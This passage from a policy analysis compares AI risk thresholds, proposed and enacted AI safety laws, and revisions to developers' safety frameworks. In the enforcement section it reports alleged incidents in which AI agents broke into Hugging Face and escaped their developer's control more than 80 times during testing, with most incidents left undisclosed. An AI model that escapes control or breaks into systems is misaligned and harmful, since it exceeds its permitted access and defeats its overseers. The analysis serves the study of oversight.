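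This threshold does not follow from the harm estimate. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the attack would add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, because it would still help with phishing and other common crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore require a much lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues say their proposal does not depend on the dollar figures. They justify it by the change from models that never complete the attack to models that sometimes do. No model had completed it before 2026.

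The proposed rule is reasonable as a warning sign. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time. The rule would have applied to both models.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. But with the method that Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement, however many runs fail. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92 percent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs fixed in advance but do not say what it should be. A company that chose fewer runs would be more likely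 to keep its model below the threshold, just as a study with fewer rats tends to find a higher "harmless" dose.

### Biological weapons and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not put a value on any of the three factors. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare in modern times to provide useful data on how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people would die. Experts can estimate the chance of passing each stage, from planning to release, but nobody can check the result against real attacks. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for models to improve, and validation by several organisations.

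Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, AI at least doubled the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues would also require most of the improvement to come from the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, because they think help with planning matters little while those stages remain hard.

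This last condition does not fit their formula. When the overall chance is the product of the chances of passing each stage, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, however hard the other stages are. If the other stages together have a 0.1 percent chance, raising the chance of a good plan from 50 to 100 percent raises the overall chance from 0.05 to 0.1 percent. The increase is small in absolute terms, but the proposed threshold is a ratio. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute terms for this reason, noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

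For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for the weakest threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, which they concluded was progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They did not try to estimate harm, because automated AI research is unprecedented and could worsen many different risks at once.

They reached it by comparing the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they read as three. That produces 15 months' worth of progress in three months, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, which produces two years' worth of progress in one year, also a gain of 12 months. Google DeepMind mentions only a "substantial" acceleration, so its policy is compatible with either threshold.

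The two thresholds are equivalent only at these durations. A company that kept up four times the old pace for a year would gain three years of progress and never cross the shared threshold. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, but even the highest of METR's estimates, 2.9 times the old pace, is well below the shared threshold of five. Anterola and colleagues calculated a factor of 2.66 for Mythos Preview. Companies can more easily accept a shared minimum if it is lax, but this one would probably not apply until well after Anthropic's own policy had called for action.

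### Bayesian networks

Multiplying factors together is misleading when one affects another. A more convincing phishing email, for example, may get past more filters and also fool more readers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such connections with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable has a set of probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

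For phishing, the variables might include how well a model writes, how much it knows about the target, whether a filter stops the message and whether the recipient opens it. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 percent of people clicked on a link in an automated, personalised message, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter worked that well in practice, about 1.5 percent of the personalised messages would lead to a click. An estimate of harm based only on the better writing would leave out most of the variables that determine it.

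A network can also show which variable matters most, so researchers know what to measure next. But it needs a probability for every connection, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that experts often disagree. They built only small illustrative networks and did not propose a numerical threshold.

Some developers have used simpler numbers. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model could be high-risk if it made people more than twice as productive at important cyber tasks, but the company later dropped this figure. Such numbers are easier to test than expected harm, but they don't measure how much harm would follow.

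### Attackers, safeguards and missing disasters

Unlike faulty equipment, attackers adapt to safeguards. If one company blocks them, they may switch to another model or another kind of crime, so the safeguard prevents less harm than estimated. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would increase the number of attempted attacks by 2 to 20 percent, depending on the kind of attack, but they warn that the increase could be far larger once AI can run attacks without human help. An estimate based on past behaviour can therefore become outdated quickly.

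Expected harm can be estimated, at least in part, without data from past catastrophes. Nuclear regulators cannot wait to see whether a reactor kills someone once in a million years, so engineers estimate that risk from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. AI developers can likewise test individual steps of an attack, and near misses and small incidents can supply more data. But developers also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, which no test of a model can show. Koessler and colleagues point out that neither governments nor companies have all the information, because governments know more about malicious groups and companies know more about their models.

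Safeguards make it hard to derive one capability threshold for every situation. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, the same model could cause more than 400 times as much harm when anyone can download it as when only vetted customers have access. A limit on harm would therefore give a different capability threshold for each kind of release. This would work if companies knew how well their safeguards performed, but a threshold that depends on an untested safeguard could be far too lax.

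### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right quantity to limit when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, since a developer is not responsible for crimes that would have happened anyway. But it is hard to determine what would have happened without the model.

Suppose attacks would cause $100 million of harm a year without AI. Two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either or both would raise the harm to $1 billion. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds no harm, given the other's release. Together the two releases add $900 million of harm a year, but a limit on marginal risk would stop neither. The problem gets worse if companies also count models they expect their rivals to release, because each could then justify a risky release by predicting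 that the others will make one.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of risk creep when companies compare new models with earlier AI, but a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer to little effect. One solution is to use the two baselines for different decisions. The total increase in risk since a fixed date could determine whether the industry needs stronger safeguards, and the increase over earlier AI could help to show how much one company can achieve alone.

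### What experts supported

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts for the OECD and the University of Oxford in autumn 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These were the average scores for having each type of threshold:

| Type of threshold | Average support |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1.13 |
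| Risk threshold | 1.07 |
| Red line, an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Threshold for the computing power used in training | 0.28 |

The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but were evenly balanced on whether exceeding one should automatically block a release (0.00). They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

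Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds was weaker, at 0.54. Private-sector experts averaged −0.08 on this question, and the others averaged 0.70. Schuett and colleagues' private-sector averages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen people from companies are included in this comparison. The survey also presupposed that thresholds were worth having, so it is weak evidence of how many experts would have preferred another approach.

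### Setting a number with default assumptions

Regulators have often set limits without the data they wanted, using default assumptions such as the factor of 100 for food additives and the straight-line model for carcinogens. They could not prove these assumptions, but they published them, so companies could see how an agency would reach a limit and what evidence might change it.

An AI regulator could do the same. Suppose it accepted $100 million of expected harm a year from a certain kind of cyberattack and told companies to assume 20 attempts a year and $500 million in damage per success. Expected harm would be $10 billion times the success rate, so the highest acceptable rate would be 1 percent. If the regulator also required companies to use the upper confidence limit from a standard test, a model that failed all ten runs would not qualify, because its true success rate could still be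 26 percent. It would have to fail all of about 300 runs. Companies would have a reason to test more, and anyone who disagreed with the result could challenge a particular assumption.

These defaults would have less support than the ones toxicologists use. Dourson and Stara could check a factor of 10 against 490 tests of lethal doses, but nobody has comparable data on how a model's test scores relate to success in real attacks. Multiplying several cautious assumptions together could also put nearly every capable model above the limit, so the threshold would no longer help a company decide which models need the strongest safeguards. A regulator could replace the assumptions about cyberattacks as incident reports accumulated. But there might never be much evidence for the assumed number of attackers using biological weapons, and a regulator would have to defend that number as a choice about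 how cautious to be.

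## Who can challenge a threshold, and who can change it?

Unlike a US agency that sets a limit on a risk, an AI developer that sets a capability threshold mostly doesn't have to defend it to people who object. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have such thresholds, but let them choose the level. Developers can also change their thresholds quickly. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, while most of OSHA's exposure limits date from 1971.

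### Four ways to challenge an agency

A company or citizen who thinks a federal agency has chosen the wrong number can do four things:

1. Comment. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. The EPA's 3 percent cut-off for greenhouse gases fell in 2021 because the agency had never asked for comments on it.
2. Read the record. The agency has to disclose the studies and reasoning behind the rule, and judges will not uphold it for reasons the agency did not give.
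3. Sue. Someone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down because it breaks the law or because the reasoning is arbitrary.
4. Petition. Anyone can ask an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. Consumer groups got the dye Red No. 3 out of food this way.

These methods can be slow, and a court that rejects a number usually sends it back to the agency instead of choosing a better one. But they let outsiders see the evidence and take their case to a judge who can overrule the agency.

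Outsiders can use only much weaker versions of these tools against a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their policies without inviting comments, and they can remove sensitive evidence from what they publish. Someone who thinks a threshold is too high generally can't ask a court to lower it. Anyone can write to a developer, but it doesn't have to answer.

### Boards, reviewers and employees

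The people best placed to object are mostly inside the company or invited by it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on its models' low marginal risk.

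A board can overrule a chief executive, but outsiders can't take a complaint to it as they could to a court. Directors also have to consider what a delay would cost the company.

Outside reviewers are more independent but have no power to stop anything. Anthropic promises a full external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers see almost everything, may not have a financial interest in the company, and have about 30 days to publish their comments. They also assess whether the company removed too much from the public version. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review at other times, but the company can reject the reviewers' conclusions.

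Employees can report that a company has broken its own rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises not to retaliate, and shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) gives some of this legal force by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous channel. These measures help expose hidden dangers and broken promises, but they are less useful to an employee who only thinks a threshold is too lax.

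### Deaths, dollars and computing power

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

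| | Models covered | Harm that counts as catastrophic | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Attorney general, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
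| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | No number | European Commission's AI Office, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They also define catastrophic risk to include only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

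The figures for deaths and damage specify how bad a disaster must be, but not how likely. California requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which leaves the same gap as "significant" does in older statutes. A one in 100 chance of 60 deaths might be material, and a one in 100 million chance probably isn't, but the law sets no cutoff between them.

A developer can also use "catastrophic risk" differently from the law. Anthropic reserves the phrase in its policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and covers California's definition in a separate document. An accident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but perhaps not under the policy.

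The EU has stricter rules than California for the thresholds themselves. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to define measurable criteria for when a risk is acceptable and to justify those criteria. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if it meets the criteria. They must send the AI Office the full document that sets out the criteria, so an official can at least ask why a developer set a tier where it did. California requires a company to describe its thresholds but sets no standard for how strict they must be.

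California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promised to act on "meaningful" assistance can argue that the assistance was not meaningful, a defense it would not have if it had promised to act at a score of 50 percent.

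### Why the laws also count operations

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a poor measure of danger, but a developer knows it before testing the model. Legislators therefore use it to decide which companies the rules cover, and rely on capability thresholds for finer judgements. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The company can argue that it doesn't, but has to supply the evidence.

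A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. To illustrate its own threshold for faster research, Anthropic supposes that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and California's main duties would no longer apply to it.

The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the main bill before the US Congress, an official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but the official could not respond if dangerous models began to need less compute.

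### What enforcement has looked like so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, but it replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The group could publish its accusation but could not sue for a penalty, because only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law.

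California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

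The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, however. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter far more.

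An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but the claim that OpenAI misled people is a separate issue. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

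The suit could give outsiders access to OpenAI's internal documents, which they have lacked, because each side in a lawsuit can usually demand the other's. It also came only four months after the incident. But it does not ask a judge to decide whether OpenAI's thresholds were in the right place. Such a suit also depends on an attorney general who wants to bring it, and usually happens only after something has already gone wrong.

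In Europe, the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. These complaints and alerts are closer to the petitions that American agencies receive than anything in SB 53 is.

### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

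The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

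Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft uses almost the same figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

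Existing rules divide the burden of proof in other ways:

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA exposure limits | The agency must show that the risk is significant | The old limit stays |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department must show an imminent catastrophic risk, but can act before a hearing | The model may be unavailable until the hearing or the order's expiry |
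| Anthropic's leaked draft | The Commerce Department must convince a court first | The model stays available |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The developer should not go ahead |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | The company must show that a model is far enough below the threshold | The company adds safeguards |

Both American proposals put the burden on the government. They differ mainly in what happens during a dispute. If a dispute took 30 days to resolve, the model could be off the market during that time under the FRONTIER Act, but could stay on the market under Anthropic's draft.

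A wrongful suspension would cost the developer money and could harm customers who relied on the model, but the government could lift it. A month of access to a model that helps people make biological weapons could do permanent damage. This difference favours letting the government act first. The best argument for Anthropic's version is that officials can abuse the power to suspend models. Hashim describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and a court hearing would make it harder to suspend a model for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act's short deadlines are another way to limit abuse, and they leave less time for a disaster.

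The word "imminent" is a problem in both bills. Someone using a model to make a pathogen might need months, and the government might not know of any particular plot. A court could reasonably decide that nothing was imminent, even though the model made an attack much more likely. The 90-day limit also suits a temporary emergency better than a lasting one, because a model that can help design a weapon can still do so three months later.

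Anthropic's draft is weaker than its earlier public proposals. In June the company called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). It also wrote that Congress should not override state law without "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures it was proposing. The October draft would override some state AI safety laws but let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

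Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law and that the wording on state laws would change. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to license evaluators. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to judge every six months whether their safeguards were adequate, according to Policy Gradients, a think tank's newsletter. Smaller developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.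 A more useful model could therefore be allowed to carry more risk, and the evaluator would have no stated rule for how much benefit offsets a given risk.

The July bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and given whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group ARI. An earlier bill, from June, would at least have barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

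In November Trahan outlined an updated version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets a minimum federal standard, which would presumably let states go further, and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. The addition fills a gap, since faster research kills nobody directly and would be hard to fit into a definition based on deaths and damage.

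Congress has passed none of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in committee, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. California may move sooner. A report commissioned by its governor proposed in November that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns, and the incoming governor has promised to work on the recommendations from January.

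### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their rules

Anthropic publishes a log of every revision to its policy, with reasons for most of them. The classification here is based on whether a change asks more or less of the company:

| Version | Main change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Loosening | The deadline left too little time for better tests |
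| 2.0 | The company must argue that a model is well below a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance | Mixed | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening | To clarify when models need more than the existing safeguards |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
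| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Loosening | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Adequate safeguards are no longer an unconditional requirement, but the company must publish risk reports | Looser duties, more disclosure | A company that stops alone may leave less careful rivals in the lead |
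| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarifying | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Tightening | None in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Clarifying, by Anthropic's account | To match the danger more closely |
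| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not count as acceleration | Narrower threshold | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |
| 3.4 | Fewer staff must see unredacted risk reports | Loosening | Some information is very sensitive and the company is growing |

Several of these changes came just when the old rule had become inconvenient. Before version 2.0, Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It disclosed these lapses on its policy page and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility as well as better tracking. The delay was trivial, and a longer interval between tests may well have produced better ones, but Anthropic was judging its own performance when it missed the deadline and then doubled the interval.

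Version 2.2 is harder to defend. It took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the security standard it had just relaxed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute. Anthropic's reason is plausible for biological weapons, since one stolen copy of the model may matter less than thousands of users who can get around its safeguards. But Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of changing the rule to meet a launch date.

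Version 3.0 made the largest change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 keeps that standard mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. In November 2026 a group of critics published a statement accusing the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The promise did become weaker, but "quietly" is unfair because the company publishes its changes. Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, but every rival could make the same argument.

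Even a clarification can move a threshold. Readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubled productivity, a much easier test to meet. The July change matters if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold, so neither change prevented that finding.

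Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds. In September 2025 it tightened its framework by extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research, because such models can be dangerous before any customer uses them. OpenAI's experience the following summer supports this reasoning. The weakness is that Google DeepMind decides what counts as large-scale.

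### How outsiders scored the policies

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria to compare twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

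The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and SaferAI chose the standard and the weights. A young industry was also unlikely to match one with decades of practice. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the combined best practices and the median score was widest for governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. Companies could therefore do much better without waiting for new science, particularly on governance questions such as who makes a decision and who checks it.

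*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. If a company keeps no log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

### Which procedures could carry over

Publishing reasons for a change is the easiest practice for AI developers to borrow from regulators. California already requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of an important change, and signatories to the EU's code must keep a log that explains how and why they changed their framework. But if the reasons appear only after a change takes effect, nobody can object to them beforehand. A developer could publish a draft two weeks before a change takes effect and answer the main criticisms. That would be a very short comment period by an agency's standards, but much better than not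 having one.

Fixed review dates are less useful for AI. SB 53 and the EU's code both call for a review at least once a year, which is more frequent than the EPA's eight-year cycle for pollution controls. But OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, so both ratings would have fallen between reviews at a company that reviewed its policy every January. An annual review is a reasonable minimum, since it prevents a threshold from staying in place only because nobody has looked at it, as happened with OSHA's limits. Developers also need to review thresholds after certain events, such as a serious incident or a test that can no longer rule out danger. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

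Outside sign-off would do the most to open thresholds to challenge, but it is also the slowest of the three. Anthropic gives its reviewers about 30 days, and METR's study of the company's research pace took 11 weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced its doubts. If an outsider had to approve every finding, they would often have to delay a release or give approval without a proper review. Government rules are even slower. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in less time.

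The delay matters much less if it applies only when a developer loosens its policy. A developer that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its policy the same day. It seldom has an urgent safety reason to relax one, so it can wait a month for an independent reviewer to agree. If this rule had applied in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to persuade the reviewer that insiders were not a serious threat, meet the old security standard, or delay the release of Claude Opus 4 by a few weeks.

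Companies might respond by writing laxer policies from the start, or by calling every change a clarification. A minimum standard set by a regulator would help with the first problem. For the second, the reviewer could treat a change as a loosening if the new wording would require less of the company for any model it has already built or expects to build soon.
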